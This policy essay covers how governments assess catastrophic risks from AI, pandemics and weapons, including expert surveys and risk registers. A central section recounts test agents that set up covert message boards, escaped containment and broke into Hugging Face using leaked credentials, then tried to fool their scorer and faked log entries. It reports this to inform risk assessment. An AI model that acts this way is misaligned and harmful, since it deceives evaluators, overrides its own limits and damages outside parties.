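The British government's 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis takes a broader and less dramatic view. Its AI section covers biased decisions, fraud, child abuse images, disinformation, lost jobs, lower tax revenue and higher energy use, as well as cyber attacks and bioweapons. It gives no likelihood for any of these. Arrows link AI to the risks AI might make worse, such as a chemical or biological attack, but the report doesn't estimate how much worse.

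This approach suits a document meant to start discussions, and it includes harms that an assessment of global catastrophe would miss. But a minister couldn't tell from it whether the arrow to bioweapons matters more than the arrow to fraud. The section's main figure, from a 2023 review, is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. That measures what companies put into their models rather than what the models can do.

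Officials do not discuss loss of control in the section. They come closest when they say that advances in AI could outpace safety measures. Their longer-term uncertainties are about jobs and an arms race between countries. They do not mention that the technology department's AI register includes loss-of-control scenarios.

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. Governments backed the report, but it does not set out any government's policy. The experts classified loss of control over AI as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and treated threats to human autonomy as a separate, systemic risk. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. They reported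 that specialists disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

Bengio and his colleagues write that governments may choose measures that don't work if they act before the evidence is good, but may leave people exposed to harm that arrives quickly if they wait. Testing what AI can do is one way to get evidence sooner.

### What government tests add

In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The institute had built a simulated company network and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

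Such a test lets an assessor measure how far each model gets through a long attack by itself, and repeat the measurement when a new model appears. In 2024 she could only ask experts whether AI might one day carry out such an attack. Because a government body ran the test, she also doesn't have to rely on a company's account of its own product.

But the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The estimate is also imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate.

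Even an exact success rate is not enough to predict how often attacks will cause harm. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attacks on poorly defended networks and 3% of attacks on well-defended ones. If criminals make ten attempts a year, they will succeed about three times a year against poorly defended networks and about once every three years against well-defended ones. The test can help estimate these success rates, but not the number of criminals, how well networks are defended or the damage each successful attack would do.

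Models may also behave differently during tests. Bengio and his colleagues reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests. If a model recognised a test and behaved more carefully than it would elsewhere, or did worse at a dangerous task than it could, the result would understate the risk.

Assessments can also overstate the risk. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but an ordinary criminal could get less from the version on sale. One such test went badly wrong in July 2026.

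### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as *agents*, meaning that each could use a computer to work through a task by itself. During the test, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others and was not one of their targets.

The fullest accounts are an OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published on 26 August 2026. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

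The behaviour began in May, during training. OpenAI had blocked some agents from the internet but let them fetch software from an internal server that many of them shared. On 12 May an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note on the server, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and left their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this activity.

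Agents took control of the server in late June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' heavy use of the server caused it to fail on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident managers had not understood that agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

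By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and had reached the internet again. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR counted about 1,200 of them on the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to cheat.

Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents took less than four hours to find a method that worked for every task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check *how* they had got their answers and disqualify them, so they spent days trying to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might help the group. OpenAI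 had never set up the check they were trying to beat, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first day and passed.

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them. On 11 July agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 eventually took part. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

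*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in a day later and then began to contain it. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the exposed login details, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

METR's investigators read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined in because they thought it would help the others. They also found that the agents mostly wanted information about the scorer rather than the test answers. Early reports had suggested that the agents hardly knew what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they might not have considered it cheating and were looking for the answers.

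Over 90% of the 533 agents METR examined from the message board at that time joined the attack. At least one refused, and a reader's comment on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes that agent's reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious.

METR also found that some agents had faked entries in the record of their actions, in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. These were all small trials, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing fakes, and the same methods could also deceive an investigator.

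METR's findings have other limits. OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions in advance. It could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR said that, except where stated, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. METR could not run new tests on the main model involved. Because there were so many records, it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

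The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### Neither an attack nor an ordinary accident

British officials classify a threat as malicious if somebody seeks to do harm. Under that definition, the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was not malicious. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it, and no criminal or foreign government directed the agents. The agents were pursuing a test score, and damaging Hugging Face was only a means to it.

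The escape differed from a laboratory accident because the agents were looking for a way out. Engineers can repair a drain that leaks virus into the soil, as one probably did at Pirbright, and the virus will not look for another route. When OpenAI blocked their routes to the internet in early July, the agents found another in about a day. Calculating the chance of an escape by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would have repeated the mistake that critics found in the Kansas laboratory assessment. It would have been a worse mistake here because the agents were searching for weaknesses in the safeguards.

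OpenAI has described the break-in in two ways. Its technical report calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, which makes the break-in sound like an accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which sounds more like misconduct. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI to do what its makers want) as of security.

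The classification also depends on who makes it and when. Between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face saw intruders using stolen login details and had good reason to treat the incident as an attack. A week later, OpenAI established that its own test was the source. An official collecting statistics could have counted the incident twice, as a malicious attack based on Hugging Face's report and as an accident based on OpenAI's, or left it out of both totals because it met neither definition.

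In the British register, the choice would determine how many years ahead officials looked and whether they studied intent and capability or past cases. They need parts of both methods, because past cases show how often agents escape but not what an agent could do next, which takes an analysis of capability and vulnerability.

The agents had written down their reasoning in far more detail than most human plotters do, and OpenAI had the records. Spies could not have discovered the plan by watching a terrorist group, because there was no group until the test began. An intelligence agency could therefore learn more about this kind of threat from AI companies' logs than from its usual sources, provided that the companies shared them and the agents had not altered them. The logs could provide evidence of intent in the limited sense that the agents wrote down an aim and acted on it. Officials can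 use the word this way without deciding whether AI has wishes.

One possible solution is to assess AI agents under their own headings. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, discusses AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control. The usual analysis of attackers does not include control. For the Hugging Face break-in, an assessor using these terms would say that the agents had high capability, an aim that was harmful only in its side effects, and operators who could have stopped them but did not notice in time.

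By that description, this was only a partial loss of control. The agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days, but there is no sign that OpenAI would have struggled to regain control once it understood what was happening. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded on 12 July when many of their runs ended. METR does not know why so many ended at once.

### What one recorded case changes

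Since July, assessors describing loss of control have been able to start with a record of AI agents that got past their controls, organised themselves without instructions and attacked an outside company. Before then, they had to start with a hypothetical case. In 2024, Willis and colleagues called these steps thought exercises.

The more likely she already thought such a break-in was, the less it should raise her estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: agents break out and attack outsiders, they then disrupt essential services across a country, and nobody stops them before the damage becomes catastrophic. If she had given each step a 10% chance, assuming the one before it happened, her estimate was one in 1,000. The break-in shows that the first step can happen, so if she now treats it as certain, her estimate rises to one in 100. A colleague who had already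 given the first step an 80% chance would raise his estimate by only a quarter.

The estimates for the other two steps could go up or down. The agents' ability to organise is a reason to raise the second, and OpenAI's slow response is a reason to raise the third. But companies will now watch for message boards, and OpenAI has promised better isolation, monitoring and incident response. It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is better evidence about AI in testing than about AI in general use, where most systems are.

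An assessor also cannot easily turn the case into a base rate. The 700 agents that took part shared information and copied each other, so they count as one incident, not 700. She would also need to know how many comparable tests companies had run without trouble, a number they do not routinely publish. Even then, the rate would describe the models that escaped, not the more capable ones that will follow.

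METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, which is the most important question for estimating the risk of catastrophe. Most of them overrode their own view that the attack was wrong in order to help other agents cheat. That doesn't mean they would have cut off a hospital's power for the same purpose, but nobody has ruled it out.

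### How close a serious loss of control is

Some researchers and officials regard loss of control over AI as a serious national risk within the next few years. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) of RAND list it with cyber attacks and bioweapons as a catastrophic harm of growing concern. Two years earlier, other RAND researchers had treated AI takeover as largely speculative. However, the 2026 paper examines ways to reduce the risk, not how likely it is.

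The case for a near-term risk doesn't depend on superintelligence. The agents in July had ordinary weaknesses, including conflicts over shared equipment and a false belief about the scorer, yet they broke into a well-known technology company. A similar break-in at a company that runs hospital computers or a payment system could cause a national emergency without threatening humanity. Government tests suggest that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete is doubling every few months, so next year's agents will probably be much more capable.

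Sceptics point out that the agents in July depended on OpenAI's computers, had weaker safeguards than public products and were only pursuing a test score. To survive a determined effort to stop them, they would have needed to run the model somewhere else, pay for or steal a lot of computing power, and stay hidden from people searching for them. Five months before the break-in, Bengio and his colleagues published their judgement that current systems could not cause a serious loss of control. The break-in does not refute that judgement, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them.

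Much of the disagreement is about the size of the event. Bengio and his colleagues mean AI that operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A national emergency planner would be concerned about AI that disrupted essential services for a week before anyone stopped it. The July break-in is good evidence that something like the planner's scenario could happen soon, because it also went on for a week and differed mainly in having a less important victim, but it is weak evidence for the scenario Bengio and his colleagues describe.

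Companies could test the points on which the two views differ. They could give agents ordinary tasks with the usual safeguards on and measure how often the agents break out, and try to shut down agents in a sealed network to see whether any resist. If agents rarely broke out and never resisted shutdown, the sceptics' view would be much stronger. If they resisted even occasionally, officials would have reason to plan for an emergency in which switching off the original computers was not enough.

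## Expert estimates and the case for giving no number

Experiments on AI agents could take years, but ministers have to decide now how much to spend on guarding against disasters that have never happened. Because there are no past cases to count, assessors usually ask experts how likely such a disaster is. Many publish the answers as probabilities. Others think these numbers mislead more than they help, and Willis and colleagues relied mainly on description in the RAND assessment.

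### Asking experts for a probability

*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of collecting and combining experts' estimates. The organisers choose the experts and write questions precise enough that everyone interprets them the same way. Each expert first gives an estimate alone, so that nobody just follows a senior colleague. The experts then compare answers and reasons, and can revise their estimates. The organisers combine the results into a single figure or a range. In a common version, the *Delphi method*, the experts stay anonymous and respond to each other over several rounds.

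Mistakes at any stage can distort the result, as a 2005 American survey illustrates. Senator Richard Lugar, who had long worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, sent 21 questions to 132 experts, and 85 replied. Booker, Baxter and Scouras re-examined their answers in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

| Attack | Median, five years | Median, ten years | Average, ten years |
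|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

For each of the four attacks, at least one expert put the ten-year chance at zero and at least one put it at 100%. Lugar and his staff had chosen influential people they knew and tried to include a range of political views. The answers still reflect only the views of that group, and Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

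The questions about biological and chemical attacks were also loosely worded. They referred to "numerous fatalities", which one expert could read as 20 deaths and another as 2,000. Whether an attack counts also depends on who carried it out. Lugar had asked only about terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army for the sarin attack that killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013.

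How organisers combine the answers can matter even more. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the average is 11%. An assessor who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the average to calculate expected deaths, but then one careless answer can determine the result. The median avoids this by ignoring how extreme the highest answer is, but it does so even when the expert who gave that answer knows something the others don't.

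Lugar's report also said that the combined risk of an attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not get these figures from the averages or medians. If the four attacks are independent and each has its median probability, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75), or 48%, and the ten-year chance is 67%, both close to the report's figures. Readers could have judged whether independence was a sensible assumption if the report had stated it. Booker and colleagues advise organisers to test their questions first, ask experts for their reasoning as well as their numbers, and document everything.

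### Likelihood and confidence

A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so intelligence agencies and the officials who score the British register rate their confidence separately. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, bars them from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse "we have high confidence" with "this will probably happen".

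The amount of evidence behind an estimate affects how quickly it should change. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of an accident at 10%. One has seen accidents in 100 of 1,000 similar cases, the other in one of ten. If an accident happens in the next case, the first analyst's rate rises to 10.1% and the second's to 18%. A minister who reads only "10%" can't tell whether one more accident would barely change the estimate or nearly double it. Analysts of emerging technologies usually have as little evidence as the second analyst, or less.

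The standard British scale of likelihood terms leaves gaps between them. "Highly unlikely" means about 10–20%, "realistic possibility" about 40–50%, and "likely" about 55–75%. The gaps discourage false precision, although the national register closes them. This vocabulary works well for most subjects, but a reader told that a national disaster is "highly unlikely" may not realise that the term can mean a chance as high as one in five.

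### The Australian stress test

Australia has no published national risk assessment like Britain's. In 2025 Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for stronger AI laws, used the British method to assess AI in its AI Legislation Stress Test. It asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law about five threats. The experts came from top universities, law firms and AI companies, according to the Australians for AI Safety press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

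For each threat, the experts judged how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be if it happened, and whether existing government measures were adequate. The table combines results from the press release with the fuller results in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government.

| Threat | Median likelihood | Experts expecting at least "significant" harm if it happened | Experts calling current measures inadequate |
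|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which do a task badly or fake the result | Likely (55% or more) | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised actions, in which agents exceed their instructions | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | Likely (55% or more) | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | 77% | 84% |
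| Loss of control | 10–20% | 74% | 93% |

"Significant" harm meant at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses, and "catastrophic" harm meant over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses. Of the experts, 54% thought loss of control would be catastrophic if it happened, compared with 42% for dangerous capabilities, 17% for open-weight misuse and 9% for unauthorised actions. The experts made dangerous capabilities their top priority for policy, although that risk had neither the highest likelihood nor the highest severity, so they were presumably weighing the two together.

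The percentages look more exact than the answers were. They match the bands on the British scale, so the 10–20% for loss of control is the range British analysts call "highly unlikely". The researchers' article in The Strategist, *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), calls it "far from a remote chance". Both descriptions are accurate, but they would give a minister quite different impressions.

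Good Ancestors is a charity that wants an AI law, so it has a reason to invite experts who already worry about AI, and readers should allow for this. It made its scenarios and definitions available so that regulators and security agencies could repeat the exercise with other experts. They would need to separate the threats more clearly, because one incident can fit more than one of them. The definition of loss of control includes an AI system bypassing containment, and the example of an unauthorised action is an agent that breaks into a confidential database. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did both.

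### The comparison with a pandemic

The researchers compared their results with the British register and wrote that loss of control was "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence". This looks right on the British matrix, because their 10–20% likelihood falls within the 5–25% that British officials give a pandemic, and the median expert rated the severity of loss of control as catastrophic.

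But the 10–20% is the chance of *at least moderate* harm, which means more than nine deaths or a cost of more than A$20 million (about £10 million). Knight Capital's software failure in 2012 cost more than 20 times that amount. The British 5–25% is the chance of a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill and kills about 840,000 people.

For example, an expert might put the chance of at least moderate harm from loss of control at 15%. She might think that 60% of such events would kill more than 1,000 people and 1% would kill hundreds of thousands. She would then answer "10–20%" and "catastrophic", as the median expert did. But she would put the chance of a disaster as large as the British pandemic at 0.15%, which is in the lowest band on the register. Another expert could put that chance at 10% and give the same answers, so the stress test can't distinguish between their views.

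Using the Australian threshold for disease would also change the comparison by putting infectious disease in the top band, because an outbreak is almost certain to kill more than nine people in Britain within five years.

The researchers also compared other AI threats with attacks on infrastructure and large chemical or biological attacks. British officials assess the likelihood of an attack over two years, but the Australian experts looked five years ahead. If the risk is constant, a 45% chance over five years is about 21% over two, which would lower the threat's British score from 5 to 4.

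The experts may still have been right about AI. To compare AI with a pandemic, an organiser could ask every expert how likely each is to cause more than ten, more than 1,000 and more than 100,000 deaths over the same period. Most of the experts considered current measures inadequate, and that finding does not depend on the comparison.

A much larger survey has a similar problem with its threshold. Researchers from Queensland and MIT asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of AI risk (University of Queensland, 2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of these carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophe.

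These two thresholds are far apart. American agencies usually value preventing one death at over $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion. Experts who gave a 10% answer could have had in mind a very expensive wave of fraud or a disaster that killed millions.

### Estimates of biological risk

Experts disagree at least as widely about biological attacks. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used the Delphi method to ask 59 people from biology, medicine, public health, security and international affairs how likely a biological attack affecting at least 100 people was in the next ten years. The answers ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%. Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the others, so the average depended partly on how many biologists took part. The ten years have passed without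 a publicly known attack of that size.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, compared biological risk experts with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives both groups' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

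| Event caused by an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups differed by a factor of about four on catastrophe and a factor of 100 on extinction. Dividing the second row by the first gives the share of catastrophes that each group expected to end in extinction, which is about one in three for the experts and about one in 80 for the superforecasters. These shares are rough, because the medians in each row may come from different people. But they suggest that the groups mainly disagreed about whether scattered survivors could recover, and researchers who study food supplies and isolated populations could help answer that question.

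For its 2025 study of how AI changes the risk, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to about 0.4%.

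An annual likelihood of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, and one of 1.5% to about 7.3%. AI would raise the likelihood score on the British scale from 3 to 4. The main weakness is the assumption that results on a written test carry over to work in a laboratory. When Hong and colleagues later gave novices AI models, they found no clear improvement in the novices' practical work.

Analysts can also build an estimate from stated assumptions and ask experts to check it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a range for yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and gave similar medians, though with high uncertainty. The report's figures may have influenced theirs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. Still, readers who disagree with an assumption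 can change it and see how the total changes, which they can't do with a panel's average.

### The argument against a number

Willis and colleagues found a shortage of evidence on AI, and a panel of experts can't make up for it. If nobody has relevant data, asking 64 experts instead of one mainly shows how much they disagree.

Numbers also lead readers to compare risks that analysts estimate in quite different ways. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in ten for AI and one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, describes the book's figures as the author's own assessment of how likely the risks are relative to each other. Geologists can check the volcano figure by studying past eruptions, but the AI figure could change tenfold if Ord changed his mind about one step in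 an argument. A reader who learns only that one risk is 1,000 times the other doesn't see this difference.

Two risks with the same average death toll may need different responses. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) compared expert forecasts for AI with aviation safety and said the AI risk was like five Dreamliners crashing every day. Investigators can learn from one plane crash and prevent the next. A small chance of one enormous disaster could produce the same average, but years might pass without any deaths before a disaster from which nobody could learn in time. The airliner comparison makes the size of the average easy to grasp but hides this difference.

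Caveats also tend to disappear. Booker and colleagues traced nearly two decades of documents that cited Lugar's survey and found that most took the results at face value despite his warning. An official who adds "low confidence" to a probability can't assume that a newspaper or another department will keep the phrase when repeating the figure.

### Describing causes and grading the evidence

Willis and colleagues instead explained what could cause each threat, how the damage might spread, what analysts don't know, whether the risk is likely to grow in the next decade, and what might reduce it. They gave likelihoods where they thought they could. They also said how good the evidence was. For example, they judged it inadequate to show that AI would turn existing problems into a global catastrophe.

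Analysts can present this kind of assessment as a chain of causes, with a judgement of the evidence for each link. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, it might look like this.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A worker catches an infection | Good: hundreds of recorded cases, though many go unreported |
| The infection starts a local outbreak | Limited: a handful of recorded cases |
| The outbreak becomes a pandemic | Poor: two possible cases, both disputed |
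| The pandemic causes lasting global collapse | None from modern history |

Even without a probability, a minister could use this table to identify two measures that she could not infer from an overall figure of 0.1%. She could fund better reporting of infections to improve the evidence for the first two steps, and faster contact tracing to break the chain at the third.

A detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's typical answer was about three times as high, even though two events together can't be more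 likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine. An assessor who describes an AI disaster in ten vivid steps may have the same effect on readers, who without a number may not notice that each added step makes the story less likely.

Grades of evidence are also easy to misread. "Inadequate evidence" that AI will cause a catastrophe could mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that they hardly looked. A minister can't tell from the grade whether to act while research continues. RAND's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a notice of the report, says the researchers recommended making plans where the evidence is adequate and adapting plans where the uncertainty can't be resolved. Officials who follow the second recommendation still have to decide how much money each kind of plan should get.

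### The probabilities hidden in priorities

The main reply to RAND's approach is that anyone who sets priorities relies on probabilities, whether or not they write them down. Suppose a minister who wants to save the most lives can spend £20 million either on halving the chance of an AI accident that would kill 10,000 people or on safer roads that would save ten lives. If *p* is the chance of the accident without the AI programme, the programme saves *p*/2 × 10,000 lives on average, which equals ten when *p* is 0.2%. A minister who chooses the AI programme is therefore acting as if *p* is above 0.2%, and one who chooses the roads as if it is below.

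This calculation also makes the experts' task easier, because they only have to agree on whether *p* is above or below 0.2%. Officials must still estimate how many deaths the accident would cause and how much the programme would help, and those estimates may be as uncertain as *p*.

A stated probability can also be checked. A common measure is the *Brier score*, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. None of the attacks in Lugar's survey had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote, so the four median ten-year forecasts score 0.066 on average. A forecast of 1% for each attack would have scored 0.0001.

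But the low-scoring sceptic may have been lucky. If the four medians were correct and the attacks independent, there was a 33% chance that none would happen in ten years. Another of Lugar's questions is a better test. The median expert expected six more countries to acquire nuclear weapons within 20 years, and only North Korea is known to have done so. If six had been the correct expectation and countries had decided independently, the chance of one or none would have been about 2%. So these experts probably overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Nobody could have shown this if they had written only that the danger was "serious".

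### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI experts gave about 9%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. The experts' forecasts were better than the superforecasters' but still far too low.

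These four failures are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because faster general progress in AI would cause them all. They also show only that the forecasters misjudged what AI would be able to do, not that they misjudged how dangerous it would be. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on settled questions and their views on existential risk, so an assessor can't use the record to decide whether to trust the 0.01% or the 1% estimate for extinction.

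Forecasts that depend on AI's abilities can become outdated. In the institute's study of epidemics, the median expert did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030. A model released in April 2025 had already done so, according to tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. By the experts' own reasoning, this raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% without new safeguards. An official who had recorded only the lower figure would have been using an outdated estimate.

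Organisers of expert surveys can make estimates easier to update by asking about danger and AI progress separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June, asked for many of its forecasts under specific scenarios for AI progress. Suppose experts think a disaster has a 1% chance of happening if progress is slow and a 6% chance if it is fast, and they give fast progress a 30% chance. Their overall estimate is then 2.5%. If progress turns out to be fast, an official can switch to 6% without convening another panel. The survey closed a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so some forecasters might now change their estimates for each scenario too.

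A description of causes is the better guide when officials choose where to intervene, especially if estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of 100. It also helps with a new threat that nobody knows how to turn into a precise question. Officials need numbers, however, to divide a budget, to track whether a risk is growing, or to learn which experts to trust. The range often matters more than the central figure. In the road safety example, if experts put the chance of the AI accident between 0.5% and 5%, the AI programme is worth funding even at the lowest estimate. If they put it between 0.01% and 1%, the range includes the 0.2% break-even point, so a minister would do well to pay for more evidence first, if it can arrive before the decision is due.

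## What governments do with the assessments

An assessment has an effect only if someone has the duty and the money to act on it. British officials have given departments such duties for biological risks, but have done less for AI. Congress included duties in the 2022 Act that required the American catastrophic risk assessment, but set no deadline for one of the most important duties.

### Planning for consequences in Britain

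British officials plan for consequences that many risks share, so departments don't need separate supplies for every risk they are responsible for. The UK government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency, according to its guide to the 2026 register.

Preparing for consequences that several risks share makes it easier to justify spending on unlikely disasters. Suppose a set of emergency generators would be useful after a cyber attack, a storm or a software failure, which have a 2%, 3% and 4% chance, respectively, of happening over five years. If the three are independent, there is an 8.7% chance that at least one will happen. A minister who thought each risk too unlikely to plan for on its own might still buy the generators.

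Much of the response happens locally. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers that each draw up their own risk register. They all give high priority to flooding, pandemics, terrorism, severe weather and the loss of water. Hardly any of the guide's examples of other priorities in each area involve new technology. Gloucestershire plans for cyber attacks on local services, and Wiltshire and Swindon for safety at high-security research sites, but none of the examples mentions AI. That may not matter much during a blackout, because a council has to keep care homes warm whatever the cause.

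Planning for shared consequences works less well for very large disasters. Officials warn that a water failure could overwhelm the usual response if it affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks or months. They might then consider moving people to areas that still had water, but this would be impossible if the whole country had lost its supply.

### What Britain has bought and practised

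In its July 2026 report on the Biological Security Strategy, the UK government names who is responsible for each of 15 outcomes. The Cabinet Office, for example, is responsible for tested response plans, and the Ministry of Defence for microbial forensics, which includes working out whether somebody has engineered a pathogen. Three departments share responsibility for reducing the spread of infectious disease, which makes it harder to hold any one of them to account.

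The government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity laboratories and about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness. Another £115 million is for defences against threats from AI, including autonomous agents. Much of the laboratory network has not been built yet. At the time of the report, officials had appointed a main contractor for the site at Weybridge and were waiting for final approval of the business case for the one at Harlow.

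Officials say they are on track to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028, but some of the commitments are easy to meet. One was to extend a hospital testing programme from ten NHS trusts to "up to 30", which sets no minimum. The programme had reached 18 sites. It looks valuable, because its tests read all the genetic material in a sample and so may detect an engineered pathogen that nobody is looking for. They also take seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. The decontamination target is also modest, since it covers only small and medium-sized biological incidents.

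The government also ran Exercise Pegasus, which it calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Over three main days, thousands of people, from first responders to ministers, responded to a simulated outbreak of a new virus from a fictional island. The designers kept the disease secret beforehand so that nobody could prepare for it. Officials plan to publish the findings in winter 2026, about a year after those three days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended publishing such findings within three months.

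Parliament can also check on preparations through the annual statement on national risks and resilience, which the government promised in 2022. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave the first in December 2023. MPs can use it to question one minister about the whole system rather than asking each department about its part. However, the minister decides what to include, so the statement is a poor substitute for an independent audit.

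### The American annex

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together on emergencies. The annex must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident, work with states and charities, and get relief supplies from allied countries. It must also cover warnings to the public and ways to make people less dependent on government help.

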